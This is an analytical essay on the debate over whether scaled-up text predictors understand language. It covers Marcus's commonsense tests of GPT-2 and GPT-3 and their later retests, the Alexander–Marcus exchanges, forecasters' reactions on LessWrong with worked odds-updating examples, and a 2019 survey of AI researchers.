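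Seabrook's article came closest to giving a date. Sutskever told him that researchers could not rule out reaching understanding "when the neural net gets as big as the brain". Seabrook added that, at the current rate of growth, neural networks could match the brain's raw processing capacity in five years, or 2024. A reader could combine these statements into a forecast of understanding by 2024, but neither man made that forecast.

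The combined forecast would also have needed doubtful arithmetic. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Seabrook put the number of connections in the brain in the trillions. If the parameter count grew tenfold each year, it would reach 150 trillion in five years. But the computing needed for training depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. If both grow together, ten times the computing power allows only about 3.2 times as many parameters, which would give about 470 billion after five years. In any case, nobody had shown that a parameter performs the same function as a connection in the brain.

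### Where the claim stands in 2026

Alexander was more guarded in a later essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, where he wrote that GPT had not yet shown whether statistical AI could do everything the brain does. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, written after GPT-3, takes a similar middle position, arguing that nearly everybody was either too impressed by the idea of making language models larger or not impressed enough.

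The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from mathematics, the subject of Alexander's thought experiment. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on the problem, said the solution was from "The Book", the mathematician Paul Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. Lichtman, Terence Tao and others then published a paper that developed the method. They wrote that the model's output had suggested it and that earlier work since Erdős's 1935 paper seemed to have overlooked it. The result falls far short of a proof that P differs from NP, but it is hard to describe as rearranging sentences from the web. Some readers pointed out, however, that mathematicians also invent new concepts and definitions, which proving a theorem does not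 require.

GPT-5.4 Pro, however, differs from GPT-2 in more than size. Companies still begin by training a model to predict text, but they now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Many systems can also run programs or search the web. These additions supply some of what Pinker and Ferrucci found missing in 2019, such as a goal other than predicting the next word and procedures outside the network. Such a system's successes and failures may therefore be due to prediction, to the later training, or to both.

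*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues against scaling in the strongest terms. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, the essay means a system that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person. It lists six problems in the way of AGI and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The claim seems too strong for generalisation, given a proof that specialists had missed.

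A better objection is that AI systems need much more data than people do to learn. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours and are still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. Those cars are not text predictors, but GPT-2 had the same weakness. It was trained on 8 million web pages and still described a unicorn as having four horns. Scaling can make a system more capable without making it learn as quickly as a person does. Whether that counts against the optimists depends on what they meant by general intelligence. Alexander's imaginary prover had almost unlimited data, so it would have passed his test however slowly it learned.

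A cleaner test of the 2019 claim would compare a current model, before any reinforcement learning and without tools, with the finished system on problems neither had seen. This test would still be imperfect because the web now contains a lot of text written by other AI systems. A model that learned only by predicting that text could pick up some of what those systems gained from their later training.

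## The sceptics' tests: Gary Marcus and the charge of pattern matching

In October 2019 Gary Marcus reported on Twitter that GPT-2 could not do sums a small child could do. He then tried other kinds of question and published the results in January 2020 in "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence", an essay for The Gradient. Earlier critics had mostly looked for mistakes in long passages of GPT-2's prose. Marcus wrote short prompts with an obvious right answer, which made the failures easier to see and the tests easier for others to repeat on later models.

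### Marcus's prompts

Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2 had several strengths. He found its sentences almost always grammatical and generally idiomatic. It kept to the subject and characters it was given, handled typing errors, and could often name an eclipse from a description of one. Nobody had written rules about boats or animals for it, so all of this came from one training method and a large body of text. He was also struck that it could match a birthplace to a language. When the speaker in a prompt grew up in Athens, GPT-2 continued the text with a claim to speak fluent Greek. It gave Italian for Rome and Mandarin for Shanghai.

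GPT-2 did badly on Marcus's arithmetic prompts. He described two trophies on a table, added another and asked for the total, and GPT-2 answered five. When the prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". According to Marcus, Yann LeCun replied that the problem was peculiar to numbers and that nobody had trained the network on them specifically.

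Marcus therefore tried prompts without numbers. GPT-2 failed to keep track of where people had left their keys, and it completed a prompt about a broken water bottle with beer coming out. It also failed at simple logic. From the premises that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it produced the conclusion that "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". From the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the prompt. These results answer LeCun's objection fairly well, since a weakness with numbers would not explain errors on prompts that contain none.

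At the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Marcus introduced a pilot benchmark of such problems, and GPT-2 got about 20.6 per cent of them right. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives two of the items. In one, someone has dropped clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2's answer for where the clothes were was "at my mom's house". In the other, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2's answer for the total was seventeen. The essay doesn't give the number of questions or a human score, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of how often GPT-2 failed on problems that Marcus had devised to expose a weakness.

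The pattern in the errors is more informative than the percentage. GPT-2 nearly always produced the right kind of answer, such as a number or a place when the prompt called for one, but it chose the wrong number or place. Training strongly rewards this partial success. The penalty for picking blindly from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is 15.6 bits per word. If a model can only narrow the next word to, say, 20 small numbers, and divides its probability equally among them, the penalty falls by nearly three quarters, to 4.3 bits, even though the model hasn't done the sum.

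### How much a wrong answer proves

GPT-2's answers also changed between runs. Marcus described a man from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, then asked for the man's most likely language. Its answer was Greek on one run, Latin on another and Coptic Arabic on a third. Marcus took this as a sign that the model had no firm understanding of what the words meant.

Defenders of these models read the same variation differently. Because the program picks its words at random, a single wrong answer shows only that the right one was not certain. Suppose GPT-2 gave "Greek" a probability of 40 per cent. It would be wrong 60 per cent of the time on a single try, yet in three tries it would produce "Greek" at least once 78 per cent of the time. Whether such a model knows the answer depends partly on how "knows" is defined. It has clearly learned something about Delphi, but its answers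 are not reliable.

Some of Marcus's prompts also invited wrong answers. He tried five smaller places to see whether the link between birthplace and language would hold, and only Figueres, in Spain, gave the expected result. In GPT-2's other completions, speakers from Trenton and Cleveland claimed fluent Spanish, one from Hamburg claimed English, and one from Mykonos claimed Creole. But GPT-2 had learned only to predict what people write, and Americans writing for other Americans hardly ever say that they speak fluent English. Someone from Hamburg who writes in English might well mention speaking it, so only the Creole is plainly a bad prediction.

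This defence works for a few of the items, but not for those about trophies, frogs or dry cleaning, where no ordinary writer would continue the text as GPT-2 did.

### Why Marcus blamed the method

Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on the old philosophical question of how much of intelligence is innate. Nativists, among whom he counts Plato, Kant, Noam Chomsky and himself, hold that intelligence grows from built-in starting points, such as a universal grammar or an innate grasp of objects, space and time. Empiricists, following John Locke, hold that experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 was a general-purpose network trained on 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or notion of an object, so Marcus thought it came about as close to Locke's blank slate as anyone could build. He wrote that empiricism had "been given every advantage in the world" and had not worked.

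Marcus acknowledged that part of the experiment had succeeded, calling GPT-2 "both a triumph for empiricism" and a sign that researchers should consider other approaches. GPT-2 had learned grammar, the subject of nativists' most famous claims, well enough to write almost faultless sentences. He thought it failed at reasoning and at following events.

"Every advantage" was also an exaggeration. Marcus pointed to the billions of dollars that had gone into systems like GPT-2, but Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 itself would cost about $50,000. An experiment on that scale is weak evidence of what a much larger network would learn. Suppose a text predictor of GPT-2's size had a 95 per cent chance of failing Marcus's questions if larger ones will eventually learn to keep track of events, and a 99 per cent chance if they never will. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so the failures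 should have left an undecided reader undecided. They are much stronger evidence against the view that GPT-2 already understood what it wrote.

To argue that GPT-2's failures showed a limit of the method, Marcus needed a reason to think that more text and larger networks would not help, and he offered two.

One of Marcus's arguments was that prediction is different from understanding. In response to Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be equivalent to understanding, he pointed out that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict. Shakespeare's audience was probably surprised when he compared the subject of his eighteenth sonnet to a summer's day, but followed him without trouble. This example shows that a listener can understand without predicting correctly, but it does not address Sutskever's claim that a machine could not predict perfectly without understanding.

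Marcus made a stronger case when he explained what he thought understanding consists of. *The Next Decade in AI* describes a person who hears that a shelf is empty, then that somebody has put two books on it, and then one more. The listener updates a mental picture of the shelf and gets the answer "three" from that picture, not from the wording. Marcus calls this picture a cognitive model, a record of the people and things in a situation, their properties, and what has happened to them and when. He argued that GPT-2 had no such model, and that systems without one "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right and others unpredictably wrong.

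His other reason was that neural networks have trouble with cases unlike those they trained on. He illustrated this with an example that goes back to work he published in 1998, in which a simple network learns to copy binary numbers. The training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. The network then copies new even numbers such as 1110 correctly, but when given 1111, it also produces 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is to repeat the input, whereas the network has learned that the last digit is always 0. Marcus thought that language models were making a similar mistake on a larger scale, interpolating well among familiar examples but failing outside them.

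The copying experiment does not carry over directly to GPT-2. In the simple network each digit has its own connections, so nothing learned about the first digit can help with the last. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, which removes that obstacle. The claim that reliable reasoning requires cognitive models also does not by itself settle what scaling can achieve, because a network might form such models while learning to predict, without anybody designing them in. Marcus doubted this, citing Google's chatbot Meena, which had trained on 341 gigabytes of text, more than eight times as much as GPT-2, and in his view still lacked any model of the world. Both GPT-2 and Meena were far smaller than later systems.

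Like Ferrucci, Marcus wanted a hybrid of learned patterns and explicit knowledge. His best example was CYC, a program whose developers had been writing down common-sense facts by hand since the 1980s. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, CYC could draw subtle inferences about what each character knew and intended at each point. But people first had to translate the plot into formal logic, and Marcus conceded that no system could yet do that from the text of the play. In 2020 neither approach could reliably read a story and reason about it.

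### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Besides pointing to wrong answers, the sceptics argued that many of the right answers came from shortcuts. *The Next Decade in AI* reprints an example that Jia and Liang published in 2017. They gave a reading system, older than GPT-2 and of a different design, a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks and asked who had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. It correctly answered John Elway. When they added an irrelevant sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. It had apparently been picking a name near words that resembled the question.

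The best evidence of this kind for GPT-2 comes from the Winograd schemas, on which it had scored about 70 per cent. Trichelair and colleagues had already found that word associations were enough to solve some of them. In July 2019, as Mitchell reported in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), a group at the Allen Institute for AI wrote new problems designed to exclude such associations. GPT-2 scored 51 per cent on the new problems, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

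The group's full collection, WinoGrande, has 44,000 problems. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, the researchers built it because they doubted that the best systems' scores of about 90 per cent on the original test reflected real progress. Their paper won a prize at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

The drop to 51 per cent is better evidence against GPT-2 than Marcus's prompts are, because scoring a schema involves no random choice of words and no ambiguous, open-ended prompt. The result still needs careful interpretation, since GPT-2 had also solved about two thirds of the original schemas that could not be solved by simple association. Either those schemas contained subtler clues to the answer, or the new problems were also harder in some other way. In either case, GPT-2 had little general ability to use common sense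 to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Mitchell's own trials were less systematic. She gave the 774-million-parameter version the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several runs, it produced a fluent and alarming passage supporting the claim, with links to two real scientific papers on other subjects. The same passage also included the statement that vaccines may not cause autism. Another time, the model wrote that boiling water "turns into iced water".

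OpenAI had listed mistakes like the last one as "world modeling failures". Mitchell thought the phrase too generous, because it implied that GPT-2 had a model of the world that sometimes failed. She gave the example of a woman, Susan, who goes to the doctor and gets a flu shot. A reader knows without being told that the needle hurt, that a medical professional gave the injection, that Susan wanted to avoid the flu, and that she does not live at the doctor's office. People can draw on such knowledge because they mentally simulate the visit. Mitchell wrote that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever".

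That claim is stronger than Mitchell's evidence supports. Earlier in the same essay, she says that networks like GPT-2 are notoriously hard to interpret and that it is unclear how much of the deeper meaning of language they capture. If so, nobody could be sure that GPT-2 had no model of anything. It might have had a partial model, much as the version trained on chess seemed to keep partial track of the board.

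Mitchell was also less sure about future systems than about GPT-2. Speech recognition had surprised researchers by working well on statistics alone, without understanding. She allowed that conversation might do the same with more layers and better data, but said she would bet against it.

### Could text ever be enough?

A broader objection would apply to any language model trained on text, however large, because it is given words but never the things they refer to. It can learn that "dog" appears near "bark" and "lead", but it has never seen, heard or touched a dog. Some of the cognitive scientists whom Mitchell mentions go further and argue that only something with a body can understand language. If they are right, even perfect scores on questions like those about the trophies and the frogs would not mean that a model understood language.

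Marcus did not accept this argument, though readers often confused it with his own. People had told him it was unfair to expect GPT-2 to understand the world from text without images, an objection he called absurd in The Gradient. He cited the six-word story sometimes attributed to Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn," which readers understand without a picture. He also noted that blind children develop rich models of the world. He blamed GPT-2's failures on what the network lacked internally, and doubted that adding pictures would fix them.

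Neither example quite shows that text is enough, because readers of the six-word story already know about babies and grief, and blind children can hear, touch and move around. But the objection about missing referents concerns what "understanding" should mean. It doesn't easily explain why a model's practical abilities should stop at any particular point, so it is little help in judging whether a text predictor could one day do the work of a lawyer or a scientist.

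### The reply from GPT-2's grammar

One of the sharper replies to Marcus came from an admirer of his earlier work, a blogger who wrote about transformers and had read Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) as a teenager. The book examined 21 neural networks built to model the English past tense. Psychologists had been arguing about whether such networks showed that the mind manages without rules. Marcus answered that what mattered was whether a network followed a rule, however it did so, and that the networks that worked best in effect carried one out, such as adding "-ed" to any verb, sometimes without their designers noticing.

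The blogger thought that Marcus had since forgotten his own point. In September 2019 Marcus had faulted systems like GPT-2 for having no direct way of handling compositionality, the way a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. But GPT-2 could write fluent English, making nouns agree with verbs, using irregular forms correctly and building long sentences out of nested clauses, whereas programs in 2001 had struggled with the past tense alone. So either a network of this kind handles compositionality in some hidden way, or a program can write fluently without it. Both would be important discoveries about language, and the blogger complained that the people best placed to study them were busy explaining why GPT-2 was not the path to AI.

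The argument is good within its limits. It shows that GPT-2 was evidence about language, whatever it implied about general intelligence, and the blogger was careful not to claim that GPT-2 understood the world. GPT-2's grasp of grammar was not entirely human either. Psychologists test children with invented words, such as by asking for the plural of "wug", and the blogger found GPT-2's results on this kind of test equivocal. The blogger concluded that GPT-2 could do advanced things with language without being able to do more basic ones.

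About a year later the blogger withdrew part of this. The blogger had first suggested that the transformer's design was specially suited to language and might therefore reveal something about the brain. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 made that less likely. One suggested that older recurrent networks might do as well given much more data and computing power, and the other found that transformers behaved similarly on images, video and mathematics. The blogger also admitted exaggerating how closely the new networks resembled what Marcus had wanted in 2001. Marcus had wanted networks with a great deal of human knowledge built in, and the transformer has very little built in. The blogger still held that GPT-2 had overturned some claims about what language requires, and that few scholars were checking which ones.

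### The same prompts on GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, and people repeated Marcus's tests on it. One early attempt used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of the model. The player set up a scene with the physicist Stephen Hawking, described as someone who answers clearly and correctly, and asked him Marcus's questions. The Hawking character correctly answered that drinking hydrochloric acid is fatal and that A is bigger than C. He also gave the right total for two plates with one cookie each, but said that three such plates held eight cookies. GPT-3 then generated the questioner's reply too, a polite correction that gave the answer as three. Another player needed about 20 attempts to get the right total for four plates with two cookies each.

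The scene shows how much a prompt can change the result. Like the high player ratings in Presser's chess prompts, it gave the model someone competent to imitate. Defenders therefore argued that failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might succeed. Marcus could fairly reply that a model can't count reliably if it has to be told it is Stephen Hawking before it can count cookies.

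Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote a new set of problems for GPT-3. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 trials. Most come in pairs that ran the same problem at two settings, one that always took the most probable continuation and one that allowed some chance. In the best-known failure, the prompt describes somebody with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had designed the problems to be difficult and had thrown out those that AI Dungeon handled sensibly, but GPT-3 still succeeded in 71 of the 157 trials.

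In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He also tried a similar prompt for each, in case OpenAI had trained the model to answer Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had. He counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strictly the answers were judged. He then tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and gave the new version a score of four and a half. The table shows how successive models answered some of these problems. The answers in the last column come from Alexander's tests, except for the frogs problem, which Davis and Marcus tested in June 2022.

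| Problem | GPT-2 | GPT-3 in 2020 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies, then one more | Five | – | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie each | 24 | – | 4 |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | At my mom's house | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Keys left in a pub | On an old genie in a tower in England | – | In my purse |
| Six frogs, two leave, three join | Seventeen | Seven | 5 |
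| Fluent language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | – | Greek |

Alexander saw a cycle in this. Somebody releases an impressive model, Marcus finds simple tasks it fails and says they need true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. He added that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since a better version of ELIZA could fix every complaint about the original chatbot and still have no real intelligence. But the cycle did suggest that none of the failures Marcus had published marked the boundary he was looking for.

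Alexander made a narrower bet with a reader named Vitor. Vitor had argued that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, muddled its instructions because it lacked a model of the world, and that fixing this would take something close to full human intelligence. Alexander bet that a bigger version of much the same program would solve the problem within a few years. He used the exchanges with Marcus as evidence that making a model larger fixes such mistakes.

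### What the retests measured

Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he called the improvement "zero qualitative change". He argued that larger collections of text help a pattern matcher to match patterns, but that the models still had no cognitive models of the world, so he and Davis could still break them easily.

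Davis noticed that Alexander retested only the problems the earlier model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This flaw matters a great deal for the six GPT-3 prompts. If the 2020 model had an even chance of solving each problem and retried six it had just failed, it would get three right on average without any improvement, and four or more about one time in three. Four clear successes out of six are therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

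The comparison with GPT-2 is much sounder. GPT-2 got about one in five of the problems on Marcus's benchmark right. At that rate, on a second attempt it would pass an average of about two of the nine prompts, and would pass five or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for that gain, which is presumably why Marcus did not dispute it. The gain may not come from size alone, though, because the version Alexander used had also been trained further after the original GPT-3.

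In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) addressed the selection problem by rerunning the whole set of 80 examples at a single setting. The success rate was 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2020, though GPT-3 now failed the frog example it had previously got right. With samples of this size, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with either a substantial improvement or none.

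Davis and Marcus's strict marking hid one kind of progress that they themselves described. GPT-3 was much less likely than GPT-2 to give a ridiculous answer or wander off the subject, and its errors were subtler. But an answer with one clear mistake still counted as a failure. When a diner had cold soup and no spoon, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon and, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork, and GPT-2's answer of seventeen frogs would have received the same mark.

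Marcus offered Alexander a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was essentially the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find failures. They disagreed about where the trend would lead. Alexander asked why, if GPT-2 could solve some fraction of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 a larger one, the fraction should stop rising before it reached the human level. He thought Marcus could not name a type of problem that these models would never solve.

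Alexander also questioned whether the problems revealed a missing faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with GPT-3's 63 per cent. Nobody would say that the child lacked some component that adults have. Alexander suspected that people, too, start with loose pattern matching and build up to something that works like a model of the world. One child is only an anecdote, and children learn from far less text than GPT-3 did. But the comparison weakens the inference, made by both Marcus and Mitchell, that a system that gives silly answers has no world model.

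Alexander gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 a language model built by deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, so that it might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. He was almost evenly divided on whether scaling alone could produce everything the brain does. Marcus answered the question in his title, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, with "Probably so". Stated this way, their positions were closer than the exchange had made them seem.

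### After GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on LessWrong, reported that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. By then the problems had been on the web for years, and one reader suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on them. Another reader had reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This makes simple memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out for the other examples.

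Outsiders could not settle the matter because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. This was Marcus's main complaint when the model appeared. He wrote that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures without knowing its size, design or training text. For GPT-2, by contrast, Radford and colleagues had checked the training pages against the tests in 2019 and published the overlap.

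Sceptics meanwhile wrote harder questions. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, called the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive, but after examining GPT-4's answers to 21 new reasoning problems concluded that there were good reasons to be highly sceptical of its ability to reason. Writing new problems continues Alexander's cycle, but careful testers have to do it, because old problems leak into the training text and only new ones can show whether a model has learned something general. Failures are evidence of a lasting limit only if models keep failing new problems of the same difficulty, but between 2019 and 2023 the problems went from counting trophies to multi-step reasoning.

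In February 2025, another LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argued that newer reasoning models did much better on the kinds of task he listed because they could double-check their work. It noted that these were still language models, with a great deal of reinforcement learning added. Marcus's Twitter profile at the time said that he had warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out. The post agreed that it would at some point, but said it clearly had not yet.

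Marcus argued in 2022 that language models on their own, without added symbolic systems, were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and he wrote, "If that ever changes, I can retire." That condition has become hard to apply, because a model that can write and run a program to count the frogs is arguably a hybrid of the sort he recommended. He could claim its success for his side, while an optimist would point out that the part deciding what program to write is still a neural network first trained to predict text.

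## What forecasters did with GPT-2 in 2019

On 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI's announcement, someone asked on LessWrong how surprising GPT-2 was and whether people should significantly change their estimates of AI timelines. The question drew five responses. Nobody gave a year for human-level AI, or a probability before and after GPT-2. Five responses can't represent forecasters in general, but their disagreements recur in nearly everything else written about GPT-2 and timelines that year.

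### The answers on LessWrong

A user called orthonormal thought GPT-2 made almost no difference to the chance of human-level AI within a year. They compared it with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II. Orthonormal thought neither program did "consequentialist reasoning", which means choosing an action by working out what it would lead to. Both got surprisingly far with simpler tricks and a lot of computing power. AlphaStar was good at judging how favourable a position was, and GPT-2 exploited how heavily each word in human writing depends on the words just before it.

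On longer timescales, though, orthonormal did shift probability towards earlier dates, because if computing power and simple tricks could do this much, one new technique for reasoning, combined with the same computing power, might reach human-level AI very quickly.

The description of GPT-2's trick was a little unfair, because the model's results on LAMBADA had shown that it used more than the last few words. But orthonormal's main point still holds, because a model can use a long context without reasoning about consequences.

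Another user, Darmani, had learned in academia not to trust demonstrations, because systems never work as well when outsiders choose the inputs. He didn't read much into GPT-2 because nobody yet knew how good it was. Someone replied that OpenAI had also published a large set of samples written without any prompt, and had claimed record scores on standard tests such as the Winograd schemas. Because those tests are fixed, OpenAI couldn't have cherry-picked the scores if it reported them honestly.

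The reply was right about the scores, and OpenAI had also reported tests on which GPT-2 did badly. But that July, GPT-2 scored near chance on new Winograd-style problems, which showed that even an accurate score can be misleading.

GPT-2 led one commenter to expect AI sooner, partly because it suggested that much of human thinking could consist of producing plausible continuations, an idea Scott Alexander developed in his essays. The other commenter pointed out that OpenAI had limited scrutiny of GPT-2 by withholding it. GPT-2's effect on a forecast therefore depended on how good the forecaster believed the unseen model was.

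### Updating by odds

The rule for updating a forecast shows why these people could accept the same facts about GPT-2 and still disagree. As a formula, it is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that two forecasters both give human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, or odds of 1 to 9. They also agree that if it will arrive by then, the chance that somebody would build a program as good as GPT-2 by 2019 was 60 per cent.

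They disagree about how likely a program like GPT-2 was to exist by 2019 if human-level AI is still far off. One thinks that writing fluent prose takes much of what general intelligence takes, so she puts the chance at only 20 per cent. Her likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so her odds become 3 to 9 and her probability rises to 25 per cent. The other thinks that fluent prose is fairly easy to imitate and puts the chance at 50 per cent. His ratio is 1.2, so his odds become 1.2 to 9 and his probability rises only to about 12 per cent.

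These two disagree about how hard language is compared with everything else people do. They could agree on every GPT-2 score and every mistake in the unicorn story and still disagree, so further tests of GPT-2's abilities would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

Darmani questioned the strength of the evidence itself. Suppose a strong program writes a story as good as the unicorn one in half its attempts, and a weak program in a tenth of them. A single unselected story of that quality then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the strong program. But OpenAI printed one of ten attempts. In ten tries the strong program would almost certainly produce at least one such story, and the weak program would do so 65 per cent of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The story is evidence about human-level AI only through what it shows about GPT-2, so on these figures its likelihood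 ratio for any claim about timelines can't be higher than about 1.5.

The same rule explains orthonormal's answer, which might otherwise look inconsistent, because evidence can favour some years in a timeline more than others. The next table again uses invented figures. In it, GPT-2 is 1.5 times as likely to appear if human-level AI arrives in two to twenty years as in either of the other two cases.

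| When human-level AI arrives | Probability before | Relative likelihood of GPT-2 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 0.1% | 1 | 0.09% |
| In two to twenty years | 20% | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| Later or never | 79.9% | 1 | 72.6% |

The last column is each probability multiplied by its relative likelihood, then divided by the total of the three results so that the column adds up to 100 per cent. The chance of human-level AI within a year hardly changes, while the chance within twenty years rises from about 20 to about 27 per cent.

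The LessWrong question was how surprising GPT-2 was "given past models of how difficult language learning was". The reference to past models was useful because people who had already predicted something like GPT-2 had less reason to change their minds when it came out. Sebastian Ruder, for example, had predicted in July 2018, before BERT, that pre-training would transform language processing and, through it, the rest of AI. For him, GPT-2 confirmed that forecast, and in his March 2019 newsletter he presented it as continuing a recent trend towards ever larger pre-trained models.

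People could even disagree about whether the same evidence made near-term AGI more or less likely. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest machine-learning projects was doubling about every three months, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, cited this trend in arguing that near-term AGI was plausible. In a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, revised five days before the GPT-2 announcement, Garfinkel observed that the trend could easily support the opposite conclusion. If recent progress had used far more computing power than people realised, each unit of computing power had produced less progress than they thought, and spending can't keep rising at that rate for long. The same argument could be made about GPT-2, because a more than tenfold increase in size had still left its summaries about as good as sentences picked at random.

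### Arguing about a sorted list

The other LessWrong discussion, *Implications of GPT-2*, contains something closer to a testable forecast, although it was about GPT-2 itself, not human-level AI. One participant was "pretty sure" that GPT-2 could not finish a sentence by putting the list 3, 1, 2, 2 in sorted order. Another replied that even the small public version, given that prompt, produced properly formatted lists that were "somewhat more sorted than not".

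The sceptic then became less confident, because web pages probably contain "2,3" more often than "3,2", so a program could put small numbers in order without having learned a general way to sort. He proposed a harder problem, finding the median of 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8, and predicted that GPT-2 would get such problems wrong at least one time in five. A program that picked one of the five numbers at random would be wrong four times in five, so his prediction would have held even if GPT-2 had done far better than chance.

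The sceptic had accepted that GPT-2 might solve a problem if a very similar one appeared in its training text. His opponent then asked how adding two new numbers differed from solving the same problem with different labels, since having learned addition means being able to add new numbers. The sceptic answered that changing X to Y in an equation counts as relabelling, but changing 1 + 1 to 1 + 2 does not.

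This was a useful clarification, but they had not agreed in advance how a good or bad result would change their expectations. Without that agreement, even a careful count of right and wrong answers would not have changed their timelines.

### The 2019 survey of researchers

The best source of numerical forecasts of human-level AI from 2019 is a survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues. They wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and collected answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error left some questions out for part of the sample, so they sent a corrected version and received those answers in March 2020, before GPT-3 was released. About 20 per cent of the researchers responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts.

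Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until it was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves. The combined forecast reached a 50 per cent probability in 2060.

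In a 2016 survey of a similar group, analysed in the same way, the even-odds date was 2058, 42 years ahead. In late 2019, seven months after GPT-2's announcement, researchers put it 41 years ahead. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets of forecasts.

The two groups answered different questions, however. The 2016 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 question covered only 90 per cent of tasks and set no condition about cost. That standard is easier to meet, so the 2019 respondents should have given an earlier date even if nobody's view of AI had changed, but they gave a slightly later one.

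Zhang and colleagues also contacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. These 49 answered the original question with the same wording. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-2 had made researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

The 2019 respondents predicted earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey asked when somebody would publicly achieve each milestone and the 2016 survey asked only when it would become feasible.

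| Milestone | Change in the 50 per cent date, 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Do well in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition | 29.3 years earlier |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 24.7 years earlier |
| Prove theorems of the kind leading mathematics journals publish | 11.9 years earlier |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2.2 years later |

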